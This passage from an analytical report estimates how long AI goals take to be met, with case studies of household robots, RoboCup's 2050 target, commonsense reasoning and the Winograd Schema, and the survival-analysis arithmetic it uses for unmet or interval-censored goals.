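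This history also makes the starting date ambiguous. Translation took 35 years if counted from the Japanese plan and 67 if counted from Weaver's memorandum. Using the longer figure raises the average for the seven aims from 28 years to 32. An analyst who starts counting again whenever a new sponsor revives an old goal will underestimate how long hard problems took to solve.

The second case, the Strategic Computing programme, began as an American response to Japan. DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, launched it in 1983 and spent about $1 billion on it over ten years. One of its goals was the Autonomous Land Vehicle, a military vehicle that could find its own way across country. By 1987 the test vehicle could follow a road at up to about 20 km/h, but it was much slower over open ground. DARPA ended the vehicle project in about 1988.

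DARPA later returned to the problem by offering a prize. In October 2005 five driverless vehicles completed its 212 km course through the Nevada desert. The winning team, from Stanford University, used laser scanners, satellite positioning and software that learned to recognise drivable ground. If this counts as meeting the earlier goal, the goal took 22 years to meet. That reading is generous, because the organisers gave each team a detailed list of points along the route, whereas the 1980s vehicle was supposed to plan its own route.

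The Ing Prize had a much clearer test. In 1985 the Taiwanese industrialist Ing Chang-ki offered more than $1 million for a program that could beat a young Go champion in a match without a handicap. His foundation paid smaller sums to programs that won with a large head start, but nobody claimed the main prize before it expired in 2000. In October 2015 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo, which combined neural networks with a search through possible moves, beat the European champion Fan Hui. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world.

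| Goal | Posed | Years until the sponsor stopped | Years until someone met it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translation | 1949 | 17 | 67 |
| Driverless cross-country vehicle | 1983 | 5 | 22 |
| Go program that beats a champion | 1985 | 15 | 30 |

In all three cases the wait was at least twice as long as the sponsor's commitment. These examples are well known partly because the goals later came within reach. A goal that nobody revived would be much less likely to appear in a history of AI, so the sample has its own survivorship bias and doesn't show that researchers usually meet dropped goals in the end.

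### Why dropped goals disappear from the record

The Ing Prize had an expiry date, but most goals don't, so it is harder to tell when work on them ended. MITI cut funding for speech, vision and translation during ordinary budget negotiations, and the institute carried on under the same name. The goals that private companies took over are even harder to track, because a company has no duty to announce that it has stopped working on a problem.

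Planners can also replace a goal without formally withdrawing it. *R&D History of the FGCS Project* describes how ICOT made detailed plans for each stage at the end of the previous one, to reflect what researchers had achieved. This is a sensible way to manage uncertain research, and Warren criticised the programme for being too inflexible. But the goals in later plans had already been adjusted to fit earlier results, so the project's final results match its final plan better than they match the 1981 plan.

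The wording of the goals changed accordingly. ICOT's *Aim of the Project*, from 1992, describes the aim as a new computer technology that would use logic programming to combine knowledge processing with parallel processing. The official summary that Kahaner relays gives the goal as a prototype with a thousand processors and a certain speed. Neither mentions a dictation typewriter or a Go program. The IPSJ Computer Museum, a historical collection run by Japan's Information Processing Society, likewise gives the technical goal as research on computers for "knowledge-based information processing", which is broad enough for the finished machines to satisfy.

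Final reports reinforce this, because their main purpose is to explain what the money bought. A research institute has little reason to spend pages on a typewriter it stopped working on eight years earlier, so the typewriter can go unmentioned without any dishonesty. Even people who followed the project closely lost track of its early goals. In *Report*, Shapiro (1992) describes rereading an account of the project he had written ten years earlier and finding that he remembered none of it, so he changed his presentation to open with the goals as he had first understood them.

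An analyst can do the same by starting from dated plans, calls for proposals and prize rules, and looking up what happened to each item. This works best for large public programmes that published their targets. Small projects and corporate research leave far fewer of these documents, so even a careful search will probably undercount the goals that researchers dropped early and quietly.

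## Are general household robots and the RoboCup 2050 target still unmet?

Nobody has yet built a robot that can do the housework or a robot football team that can beat the human world champions. Researchers are still working towards both, so they belong in a milestone base rate as open goals. Engineers and companies have repeatedly missed the dates they promised for household robots, but the founders of RoboCup, an annual robot football competition, set a deadline of 2050, which is still 24 years away.

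### What would count as a household robot

Machines that do a single household job are common. iRobot, for example, began selling its Roomba vacuum cleaner in 2002. A vague promise of household robots can therefore look fulfilled before the difficult part is done. In a January 2007 article, Bill Gates reported that a South Korean ministry hoped to put a robot in every home by 2013, a goal that robot vacuum cleaners alone would have met.

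A more useful criterion is that the robot does a wide range of chores, without supervision, in an unfamiliar home. This rules out Roombas, remotely controlled robots, and robots that their developers have prepared for one particular kitchen.

Judges could test a general household robot by choosing ten homes unknown to the developer and drawing fifty chores from a list published in advance. The robot would pass if it completed nine in ten chores without remote help or serious damage. These thresholds are arbitrary, but fixing them beforehand avoids the kind of argument that surrounds the Fifth Generation project's target of "90% accuracy" in translation. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested a much narrower test, in which a robot enters an unfamiliar house and makes a cup of coffee.

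### Promises since the 1960s

In 1964 the British engineer Meredith Thring wrote, for a New Scientist series on life in 1984, about a household robot that would take over routine work such as scrubbing floors, washing up and making beds. A year later Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, which clearly includes housework.

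In the late 1970s, a New Jersey firm called Quasar Industries exhibited a "domestic android" that it planned to sell within a few years for about $4,000. AI researchers who watched the demonstrations concluded that a person nearby was operating it by remote control.

The roboticist Hans Moravec made a more modest forecast in 1999. He expected human-sized robots to be able to do simple chores, such as vacuuming, dusting and taking out the rubbish, by 2010. By 2010, robots were doing only the vacuuming in large numbers of homes, and those robots were small discs.

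In September 2022 Elon Musk said that customers would probably be able to get Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, within three to five years, or between 2025 and 2027. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Musk now aims to deliver the first ones to customers in late 2027, and attributes the delay to the hands, durability and AI. If Tesla keeps to the new date, it will miss the early end of Musk's range by about two years. Even then, delivering a robot is much easier than delivering one that can look after a house.

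These statements vary in firmness. Thring was imagining a future, Simon and Moravec were making forecasts, and Quasar and Tesla had a commercial interest. An analyst should be careful about treating them all as broken commitments, but each shows that someone had posed the goal by the time it was made.

### Robots on sale in late 2026

The best-known household robot is NEO, a humanoid made by 1X. Journal du Net's *Robots domestiques* (2026) reported in August that buyers could order one for $20,000 or subscribe for $499 a month, and that deliveries to American homes were due to begin at the end of the year. 1X planned to make 10,000 in 2026, the number it said customers had reserved in the first five days. It hoped to be able to make more than 100,000 a year by the end of 2027.

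NEO can empty a dishwasher, tidy up, carry shopping and do laundry, but Journal du Net says it will need a human operator for many tasks it has not yet mastered. Employees of 1X will guide it remotely, and the company will use data from these sessions to make it more autonomous. Computerra's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), a Russian article from late October, describes NEO more bluntly as working under the control of an operator in a virtual-reality headset.

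Independent accounts of NEO's demonstrations support the cautious reading. When Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal tried the robot in October 2025, a remote operator carried out every chore she saw, and putting three items in a dishwasher took about five minutes. In July 2026, 1X showed NEO with new hands that could screw in a light bulb and pick grapes. According to Wired, cited by 钟 (2026) in *1X NEO机器人手部大升级*, engineers had programmed some of the movements in advance or controlled them remotely.

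If a remote operator can do the laundry through NEO's cameras and hands, the robot's body is good enough for laundry and the software is what's missing. The new hands have 25 independent joints, compared with 27 in a human hand by the same count, and the company gives their positioning accuracy as 0.2 mm. But five minutes for three dishes is slow even with a human in control, and Tesla still lists hands among its problems, so the hardware probably isn't finished either. *Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, 2026) concluded that NEO needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores.

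Its rivals don't change this assessment much. Figure AI is developing the Figure 03, which uses a single neural network to turn camera images and spoken or written instructions into movements. *Household robot promises to handle chores for under $1,700* (Ghoshal, 2026) describes the Nori A3, a $1,688 robot that its owner has to teach. Its maker planned a second batch of 100 for the autumn.

Sales of humanoid robots are growing quickly, but mostly outside the home. HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*, citing the research firm Counterpoint, puts shipments at more than 16,000 in the third quarter of 2026 and attributes most of the growth to theme parks, shops and other public venues. Total shipments are therefore a poor measure of progress toward the household goal, because they include robots that greet visitors.

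### Results on household benchmarks

Independent tests of household skills take place mainly in simulation. BEHAVIOR-1K is a set of 1,000 everyday activities in realistic virtual houses. The 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge chose 100 of them and gave entrants 20,000 recordings of people steering a simulated robot through the tasks, about 1,950 hours in all. Fifty of the tasks came from the previous year's contest. *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (2026) lists those fifty, which include hanging pictures, washing dog toys, loading a car and making pizza.

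The organisers ran the leading entries on test cases that the teams had not seen. He, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K*, give the official results alongside those of the 2025 winner:

| Entry | Tasks in the contest | Attempts fully completed | Average share of each goal achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Learning Collective (2025, first) | 50 | 12.4% | 26% |
| The North Star (2026, first) | 100 | 48.2% | 68% |
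| IF1001 (2026, second) | 100 | 41.2% | 62% |
| Anyverse (2026, fourth) | 100 | 32.0% | 50% |

The winning success rate almost quadrupled in a year, even though the organisers cut the time limit from 2 to 1.5 times what a human operator needed. Easy new tasks could explain some of the gain, but probably not much, because the results also improved on the original fifty tasks. IF1001, the team of He and colleagues, completed 38.1% of its attempts at those tasks in its own evaluation, while the previous year's winner completed 11.2% on the corresponding public test cases. Huawei's team, The North Star, had also entered in 2025 and placed fourth with 7.6% on the hidden test, according to BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard*.

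A robot with a 48% success rate is still far from reliable. If it had that chance on every chore and the outcomes were independent, it would finish five chores in a row less than 3% of the time. He and colleagues also found that their system had completed 79.5% of the test cases at least once across its past evaluations. That figure is an optimistic upper bound because it combines the best runs of many versions, but it suggests that most of the tasks are achievable and that consistency is the larger problem.

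The contest is also easier than the criterion. Entrants had 200 demonstrations of every task, so they could train for the exact chores in the test. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026) describes the ninth-place entry, which replaced written instructions with a learned code for each of the 100 tasks and so could not take requests for any other task. Scoring depends only on whether the goal conditions hold at the end, so a robot that knocks over a vase on the way to the sink loses no marks unless the vase is part of the goal.

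General-purpose language models may help with unfamiliar chores. Larchenko and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra control of the robot on 14 tasks where their own specialised model was weak. GPT-6 Astra completed 64% of each goal on average, compared with 11% for the specialised model. It had first practised each task in the simulator, where it could rewind after mistakes. In the last two days of practice, the researchers moved it to new room layouts, and it succeeded on 8 of 17 first attempts.

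Of these results, this one comes closest to a test in an unfamiliar home, and succeeding about half the time on the first try is impressive. But a typical attempt took 38 minutes, around 17 times as long as the simulated events, and cost tens of dollars. The simulation also paused while the model was thinking, whereas a pan on a real stove would keep cooking.

Tests on physical robots are smaller. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a paper from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the company Anyverse Dynamics, reports on 12 tabletop tasks in five household settings, with 20 trials per task. The developers' own model succeeded in 58% of trials, compared with 27% for π0.5, a widely used model for controlling robots. They also had a robot make filter coffee, which takes about four minutes. When the robot fumbled either of two steps with the filter, a correction module completed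 one step in 94 of 100 trials and the other in 82, compared with 14 and 8 when the robot simply tried again. This is good progress on recovering from mistakes, but the recipe and table were already familiar.

Developers' own figures need some caution. The same paper reports a 45.4% success rate for the full system on BEHAVIOR's public test cases, but Anyverse's entry, built with the same method, scored 32.0% on the organisers' hidden test cases. The two figures may describe different versions of the system. By contrast, IF1001's own estimate of 40.9% was almost identical to its official result.

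On this evidence, the goal of a general household robot is clearly unmet in December 2026, although success rates are rising fast. The robots on sale need human operators, and the best entry in the main independent contest fails about half the time at chores it has trained for.

### What RoboCup's founders promised

RoboCup has a much better-defined goal. Hiroaki Kitano and colleagues proposed robot football in 1997 as a standard problem for AI, with the ultimate aim of beating the human world champions. They warned that this would take decades, if not centuries. The first tournament took place in Nagoya that year, a few months after Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess.

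In 1998 Kitano and Minoru Asada set a deadline for the goal. They wrote that by the middle of the twenty-first century, "a team of fully autonomous humanoid robot soccer players shall win" a match under official FIFA rules "against the winner of the most recent World Cup".

In the statement of its objective, RoboCup justified the 2050 date by saying that only 50 years passed between the Wright brothers' first aeroplane and the Apollo moon landing, and that 50 years also passed between the invention of the digital computer and Deep Blue. This is a base rate drawn from two milestones, both famous successes. The first figure is wrong, because the Wrights flew in 1903 and Apollo 11 landed 66 years later, in 1969.

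The organisers have sometimes shortened their statement of the goal since then. Hackaday's *soccer playing robots score on human goalie* (2014) still gave the official version, with humanoid robots and FIFA rules. The website for the 2026 event describes RoboCup's long-term objective only as a fully autonomous robot team that can defeat the human World Cup champions by 2050.

The missing words could matter because one of RoboCup's other leagues uses robots on wheels, and a wheeled team might reach professional speed long before a walking one. The organisation's news releases still refer to humanoids, so the omission is probably an abbreviation. But an analyst should record the 1998 wording, for the same reason that the 1981 plan is the right standard for the Fifth Generation project.

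### From the first humanoid contest to Incheon

The first humanoid competition, held in Fukuoka, Japan, in 2002, consisted of limited challenges instead of full matches. Two full teams of eleven humanoid robots first played each other 24 years later, on 5 July 2026, in Incheon, South Korea. RoboCup's *While the World Watches Soccer, Robots Made History in Incheon* (2026) reports that B-Human, from Bremen, beat HTWK Robots, from Leipzig, 4–0.

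Some of the founders' conditions are now in place. The 2026 humanoid matches used the same balls as the FIFA World Cup, according to B-Human's *RoboCup 2026*. The robots are also largely autonomous. Saklani writes in *Move over, Messi! Robot footballers thrill crowds* that they make their own decisions during play and that humans only relay the referee's commands.

Better hardware explains part of the recent progress. *First 11 vs 11 humanoid soccer game played at RoboCup 2026* (Smith, 2026) notes that both teams in the eleven-a-side match used machines designed by the Chinese company Booster Robotics. *成功卫冕！中国队夺得2026年RoboCup机器人世界杯冠军* (刘 and 魏, 2026), a Xinhua news agency report, says that 38 teams used Booster's robots in 2026, up from 5 a year earlier. One of those teams, from Tsinghua University, won the humanoid final 6–2. The company says that teams used to spend much of their effort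 building robots from scratch and can now concentrate on perception, decisions and teamwork. Booster has an interest in saying so, but the rapid switch by competing teams suggests that they agree.

The main condition still unmet is playing against humans. In Incheon, humanoid robots played other humanoid robots, so the 4–0 score doesn't show how either team would do against people. *Chinese team defends RoboCup 2026 title* (Jiang, 2026) reports that experts think the robots still lag far behind human players in overall performance, though they are improving much faster than before.

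The robots also fall short physically. The Booster T1, which the Tsinghua team used, is about 1.2 metres tall and weighs around 30 kg, roughly the size of a seven- or eight-year-old child. To beat World Cup winners, a team would have to sprint, jump for headers and withstand tackles for ninety minutes. It would also have to be safe to play against. FIFA's rules forbid players from wearing or using dangerous equipment, and it is unclear how a referee would apply that to a metal body moving at 30 km/h.

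RoboCup describes the project as more than halfway to its 2050 goal. That is true in years, since 29 of the 53 have passed, but elapsed time doesn't measure the remaining difficulty. A win over a decent amateur team under the normal rules would be far more informative. The final progress can be quick, as in Go, where programs went from amateur grade 1 in about 2009 to beating Lee Sedol in 2016. But Go programs could improve by playing millions of games against themselves, while physical robots fall over and break. Training in simulation reduces this problem to the extent that the skills transfer to a real pitch.

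### How to code the two goals

A missed deadline shows that a forecast was wrong, but the goal may still be met. Several deadlines for general household robots have passed unmet, and work on the robots continues. The RoboCup target is set for 2050, so its deadline has not yet passed.

An analyst who records household robots as "failed in 1984", the year by which Thring forecast them, gives the goal an exposure of 20 years. Recording it as still open gives 62 years. Adding this unmet goal to the seven Fifth Generation aims, which took 28 years on average, raises the estimated mean to 31 years with the 20-year exposure and to 37 years with the 62-year exposure.

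The starting date has a similar effect. The table adds the household goal to the same seven aims, counting from different events.

| Starting point | Year | Years open by 2026 | Estimated mean for all eight goals (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thring's household robot | 1964 | 62 | 37 |
| Quasar's domestic android | 1977 | 49 | 35 |
| Moravec's forecast for 2010 | 1999 | 27 | 32 |
| RoboCup's first @Home contest for household robots | 2006 | 20 | 31 |
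| Musk's estimate for Optimus | 2022 | 4 | 28 |

Depending on the start date, the elapsed time varies by a factor of more than fifteen and the estimated mean by nine years. If the count starts when someone posed the goal, as it did for the other goals, 1964 is the best choice. Thring's description matches the criterion quite closely, and the later promises repeat it. Restarting the count in 2022 would repeat the mistake of dating machine translation from the Japanese plan.

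A later start date is also reasonable, because few people were trying to build a general household robot in the 1960s or 1970s, so those years arguably add little exposure. Many research groups have worked on the problem every year since the @Home contest began. Starting the count in 2006 instead gives a range of 20 to 62 years, and an analyst should report how much the result changes across that range.

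Counting each failed forecast as a separate unmet goal would be worse than any of these choices, because the forecasts by Thring, Simon, Quasar, Moravec and Musk concern essentially one problem and should count once. Together they have 203 years of exposure, and adding them all to the seven aims would raise the estimated mean to 57 years.

The RoboCup target involves fewer decisions. The founders posed the goal in 1997 and set the 2050 deadline in 1998, so the choice of starting year changes its exposure by only one year. Counted from 1997, its exposure by 2026 is 29 years. Adding it alone raises the estimated mean for the Fifth Generation aims from 28 years to 32, and also adding household robots, counted from 1964, raises it to 41.

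If goals take 28 years on average and the hazard rate is constant, more than a third are still unmet after 29 years, so RoboCup's goal being open at that age is not evidence of unusual difficulty. About one in nine goals lasts 62 years, the longest count for household robots, so on that count they look harder than a typical Fifth Generation aim. If robots have not won the match by the end of 2050, RoboCup will have missed its deadline too. Its goal would then have 53 years of exposure and would stay right-censored for as long as teams kept trying.

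## Has robust commonsense reasoning been achieved?

Researchers disagree about whether AI systems have common sense, whereas everyone agrees that the RoboCup goal is unmet. Common sense is the everyday knowledge that people rarely state, such as that nobody can be in two places at once. Leading models now do well on nearly all the older tests of it. Whether they have met the goal of robust common sense depends on how its founders defined it and on how reliable a system must be to qualify.

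### What McCarthy asked for

John McCarthy, one of the organisers of the Dartmouth conference, posed the goal in "Programs with Common Sense", which he presented in November 1958 and published in 1959. The paper proposed a program called the advice taker, which McCarthy and Minsky described in a progress report as a system for instructing a computer in declarative as well as imperative sentences. A user would give the program facts, and it would work out what to do.

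In McCarthy's example, a man at his desk at home wants to get to the airport. His car is at home too, and the airport is in the same county. Given a few general rules about walking and driving, the program should conclude that he can walk to the car and drive to the airport.

McCarthy wrote that a program has common sense if it automatically deduces a "sufficiently wide class of immediate consequences" from what it is told and what it already knows. He did not say how wide the class must be or how often the program may be wrong.

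### Cyc, from 1984

The longest attempt to meet the goal is Cyc, which Douglas Lenat started in 1984 at MCC, a research consortium in Austin, Texas. His team planned to write down common sense by hand. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) argued in *CYC* that the expert systems of the time, which applied rules collected from specialists, were brittle, meaning they failed on problems their builders had not foreseen. People handle such problems by drawing on general knowledge, which Cyc was supposed to supply.

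The team planned to encode the roughly 30,000 articles of a one-volume encyclopedia within about ten years, along with the knowledge that an encyclopedia assumes its readers already have. They expected data entry to take about 150 person-years, at one paragraph per person per day.

One of their examples shows why recording unstated knowledge took so much work: "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened." A reader infers that Wellington outlived Napoleon and heard about his death. To reproduce that inference, the team had to record that people react only to events they know about, that news of famous people spreads, and that rivals take an interest in each other. They eventually drew a tree of human motives to explain why anyone would pass the news on.

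In 1985 each new article required dozens of new commonsense entries, and the team expected this to fall to about one entry for every ten articles. Unusually for a research plan, the team's plan also specified what would count as failure. They would rethink the entire project if, after a few years, they were not close to encoding one example of each of the 400 kinds of article. If they were nowhere near finishing the encyclopedia after a decade, they would need "serious replanning".

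By 1995 the emphasis had moved from encyclopedia articles to the knowledge behind them. Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, reported that a person-century of work had produced about 100,000 concepts and about a million handwritten statements, such as that you have to be awake to eat. He had thought a million statements would give Cyc a critical mass, after which it could learn more by reading and by machine learning. The team had therefore met its target for handwritten knowledge, and Lenat had very high hopes for the next ten years.

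Cyc did not progress as Lenat had expected. In 2001 he predicted that, with help from the public, it would contain 100 million statements by 2007. Liu reports in *Cyc* that after forty years the project had produced 30 million rules, spent $200 million and taken 2,000 person-years of work, and finds no evidence of general intelligence. The labour was thirteen times the 150 person-years in the first plan, although that figure covered only data entry.

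Cyc found paying customers. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes how Cyc spotted possible insider dealing by inferring that two people knew each other, because an organisational chart showed they had once sat next to each other. This is a commonsense inference, but Cyc's staff had to prepare the system for each new field by interviewing experts and feeding in documents.

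The goal of the Cyc project has outlasted the project itself. In *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, an obituary sympathetic to Cyc, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote that getting machines to represent and reason about common sense "still must be done". *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues, 2025) likewise says that the aim of building something like Cyc persists. A forecaster therefore has to ask, as with the Fifth Generation aims, whether someone else has met the goal by a different method.

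### The Winograd Schema Challenge

In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test of common sense that a computer could take in minutes. The computer reads a sentence such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too large" and has to say what "it" refers to. The answer is the trophy, but if "large" becomes "small", the answer is the suitcase. Levesque called such a pair of sentences a Winograd schema, after Terry Winograd, who had published the first well-known example in 1972.

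The pairs were designed to prevent shortcuts. A program that always chose the most recent noun would get one sentence of each pair right and the other wrong. The examiners picked one of the two at random, so the program would average 50%. The rules also excluded sentences that word association could solve, such as one about a racecar passing a school bus because it was going so fast, since "racecar" and "fast" often appear together. The remaining sentences seemed to require commonsense knowledge, such as that a large object does not fit into a small container.

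*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that the only formal contest took place in 2016 and used 60 related pronoun problems, mostly from published texts. Most of the six entries relied on handwritten knowledge that covered only the examples already published, so they did no better than chance on new ones. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) dates the first better-than-chance result on the original sentences to 2018.

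| Date | Test | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Contest with 60 pronoun problems | 58% |
| 2018 | Original Winograd sentences | 57.1% |
| May 2019 | Original Winograd sentences | 72.5% |
| November 2019 | Original Winograd sentences | 90.1% |

People score around 95%. The system that scored 90.1% was RoBERTa, a language model first trained to predict missing words in a large collection of text. Researchers then trained it further on WinoGrande, a set of about 44,000 similar problems written by paid online workers.

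In his 1995 article, Lenat used a sentence about police and demonstrators, much like Winograd's, and wrote that statistics and word frequency could not resolve such questions, but he was wrong about this narrow task.

### Why the test's makers were not convinced

Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, who had developed the challenge with Levesque, wrote the 2022 paper with Vid Kocijan, whose system had scored 72.5%, and others. They concluded that the test was easy to mark and easy for people but did not adequately measure commonsense reasoning.

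One of their reasons was that some sentences broke the test's rules because word association could solve them. Other researchers had found 37 such sentences among the 273 in the standard set. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the owner has to get "it" repaired, which is easy to resolve because people repair roofs much more often than trees. But these sentences explain only a small part of the result. A score of 90.1% means 246 correct answers, so even if RoBERTa got all 37 right, it answered 209 of the other 236 correctly, or 89%.

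Leakage is a more serious concern, because models may have seen the sentences or the relevant facts during training. Kocijan and colleagues cite an analysis by Elazar and others, who found that scores dropped significantly when they corrected for leakage, lax marking and flaws in the data. Kocijan and colleagues acknowledge that this analysis covered systems trained specifically for such tasks, not the later models that succeeded without special training.

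They also questioned whether the skill would transfer to other tasks. Knowing that a large object does not fit into a small container helps equally with understanding a story, planning how to load a van and programming a robot, but a model trained to resolve pronouns might be able to use that knowledge only for pronouns. This objection was strong against the systems of 2019 but is much weaker against current models, because a single model can explain the story, plan the loading and write the program.

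Some critics doubted the test before machines had passed it, so it would be unfair to say that critics raised their standards only afterwards. In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis by email that the challenge would produce clever brute-force techniques "without solving the problem of understanding whatsoever". The following year, Craig Boutilier asked the organisers whether success on the test alone would convince them that a system was intelligent. But these early critics did not say what result would have convinced them either.

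### Scores and failures in 2026

By March 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was close to human level on two larger commonsense tests. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, it scored 95.3% and people scored 95.6%. On WinoGrande, it scored 87.5% and people scored 94%. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* places leading models at or above human level on SuperGLUE, a set of language tests that includes Winograd sentences.

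Newer scores on such tests are scarce because the main developers have turned to other tests. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (Deveci and Ataman, 2025) examined 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used to evaluate their models. Some model had scored at least 80% on most of the commonsense tests, and the three companies had adopted no new ones since 2023. Developers commonly stop using a benchmark once it no longer distinguishes between models, but the companies' headline results are now weak evidence of how often their models make commonsense mistakes.

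Stanford HAI gives more recent results on tasks that draw on common sense less directly, as of spring 2026:

| Task | Best AI system | People |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the time from analogue clocks | 50.1% | 90.1% |
| Completing tasks on a computer from written instructions | 66.3% | About 72% |

The clock result is the clearest remaining failure in these figures. Another system had earned a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad the year before, so ability on hard problems evidently does not guarantee ability on easy ones. Still, reading a clock depends on judging the angles of its hands, and a system could fail at that while understanding what time is. Several newer models released since the spring may have narrowed the gap.

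The computer tasks are also an imperfect measure. A failure might result from poor common sense, or equally from a misread button or an unfamiliar program, and people fail more than a quarter of the tasks. The best systems' success rate had risen from about 12% to 66.3%, still about six points behind people, so the remaining gap could close quickly.

Evidence of common sense about the physical world is mixed. In a study of more than 18,000 generated videos, Google DeepMind's video generator Veo 3 could simulate buoyancy and solve mazes without having been trained for either. Stanford HAI reports that robots succeed at only 12% of household tasks, but the winners of the 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge have far surpassed that figure. The remaining failures are partly due to trouble grasping and moving objects, so they do not show how much common sense the robots lack.

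### Two defensible answers

The argument that researchers have effectively met the goal starts from McCarthy's own description of what the advice taker should do. Anyone can now describe the desk, the car and the airport to a chatbot in ordinary English and get a sensible plan, then add that the car has a flat tyre and get a different plan. Current models can do this for far more subjects than McCarthy could have tested.

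They also meet much of what the sceptics later asked for. Kocijan and colleagues suggested replacing short multiple-choice questions with larger tasks, such as answering open questions about a long document or carrying out a new task from verbal instructions. Leading models now do both routinely. The paper also named self-driving cars as a technology for which weak common sense was a serious concern. Waymo's driverless cars now make about 450,000 trips a week in five American cities, according to Stanford HAI, which describes the early safety record as promising. (They mostly operate in good weather, and people off-site can step in.)

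Those who think the goal is still unmet emphasize the word "robust". A system that makes each everyday inference correctly 95% of the time would get through twenty independent inferences without a mistake only 36% of the time. With 99% accuracy, it would do so 82% of the time. People make mistakes too, but they often notice when a conclusion is absurd, and a high average score does not show whether a model would notice.

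Deveci and Ataman add that performance often drops when researchers introduce a new, harder benchmark for the same kind of reasoning. The drop may be due to the added difficulty, but models may also have done well on the old benchmark partly because similar material was in their training data. In that case, the old scores overstate how well the models would handle an unfamiliar situation.

The case for "met" is stronger for McCarthy's 1958 goal. He asked for a program that deduces a wide range of immediate consequences, which current models do, and he set no standard of reliability. An analyst who holds RoboCup to its 1998 wording should not add a reliability requirement to McCarthy's goal. Robustness is better treated as a separate goal dating from Cyc, whose founders set out to overcome brittleness. That goal remains open and will be hard to close until someone specifies an acceptable error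 rate on situations the developers have not seen.

### When the date is uncertain

Even analysts who agree that the goal has been met may be unable to say when. In 2016, the best system barely beat chance at resolving pronouns. Ten years later, the leading models can hold a sensible conversation about almost any everyday situation. No single result in between shows when the range of consequences became "sufficiently wide".

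Statisticians call such a case interval-censored, meaning that the event happened at some unknown point between two known dates. This is common in medical studies. If a patient tests negative for HIV in March and positive in September, the infection became detectable sometime between the two tests. An analyst who always records the later date makes the durations slightly too long, and one who always records the earlier date makes them too short.

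The solution is to use the whole interval. If S(t) is the share of goals still unmet after t years, the chance that researchers meet a goal between years L and R is

S(L) − S(R)

With a constant hazard rate λ, this becomes e^(−λL) − e^(−λR). Counting from 1958, L is 58 years, when the last clear failure occurred, and R is 68 years, the present. The table shows the probability of that outcome, and of a goal still being open after 68 years, if comparable goals take an average of 28 years, as the seven Fifth Generation aims did, or 60 years.

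| Outcome | Chance if the mean is 28 years | Chance if the mean is 60 years |
|---|---|---|
| Met between years 58 and 68 | 3.8% | 5.8% |
| Still open after 68 years | 8.8% | 32.2% |

Either outcome is more likely if goals take 60 years on average than if they take the shorter time. A goal met in the interval favours the longer mean by a factor of about 1.5, while a goal still open favours it by about 3.7. Whether researchers have met the goal therefore affects the estimate much more than the year in which they met it.

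Interval censoring deals with an unknown date, but it cannot settle a disagreement about what the goal means. For that, an analyst has to choose a criterion or calculate the result under several. Here are three, with the mean estimated as before:

| Coding | Duration from 1958 | Mean with the seven Fifth Generation aims | Mean with the two robot goals as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met around 2020, when models had passed the Winograd test | 62 years | 32 years | 43 years |
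| Met in the mid-2020s (2025), through general conversation | 67 years | 33 years | 44 years |
| Still open in 2026, because reliability is unproven | At least 68 years | 37 years | 50 years |

Counting from the paper's publication in 1959 would shorten each duration by one year. If the analyst instead treats robustness as a goal posed in 1984, it has been open for 42 years. Adding it to the seven Fifth Generation aims then gives a mean of 34 years. Including both McCarthy's goal and Cyc's would count much of the same research twice.

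The choice has the opposite effect in a list that contains only achievements, where a stricter standard for common sense leads to a more optimistic estimate. A forecaster who considers common sense achieved by 2020 adds a 62-year success to the seven aims, which raises their average from 28 to 32 years. Leaving it out as still open keeps the average at 28.

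## What do lists of goals fixed in advance show?

Suppose a forecaster lists thirty AI goals today and checks them all in ten years. Unmet goals will still be on the list, so the forecaster can count them without searching old plans for forgotten ones. A stricter standard can move a goal such as common sense from "met" to "open", but the goal still counts toward the total. All the goals also have the same starting date, so none looks quick merely because it is recent.

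A list fixed in advance avoids most survivorship bias but not selection, because someone still decides which goals to write down. People tend to choose goals they can describe precisely and that seem neither trivial nor hopeless. If most of the goals look only a few years away when the list is written, researchers will probably meet a large share of them, and a forecaster can learn little about harder goals from that share.

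### The 2016 expert survey

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey from May and June 2016 that asked machine-learning researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones. The team contacted 1,634 people who had published at two leading conferences in 2015, and 352 replied. At least 24 people judged each milestone. Some gave the year by which they thought AI would have a 50% chance of reaching it, and others gave the chance that AI would reach it within a fixed number of years. The team fitted a curve to each person's answers, then averaged the curves to find the year by which the group's combined estimate reached 50%.

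The table shows eight of the milestones, with a rough judgement of where each one stands now.

| Milestone | Median forecast | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the best humans at the video game Angry Birds | 2019 | Open |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | Met in 2019 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-shop employee | 2022 | Open |
| Write a school history essay that earns high grades | 2026 | Met in 2023 |
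| Outrun the fastest humans over 5 km on two robot legs | 2028 | Met in 2026, judging by a longer race |
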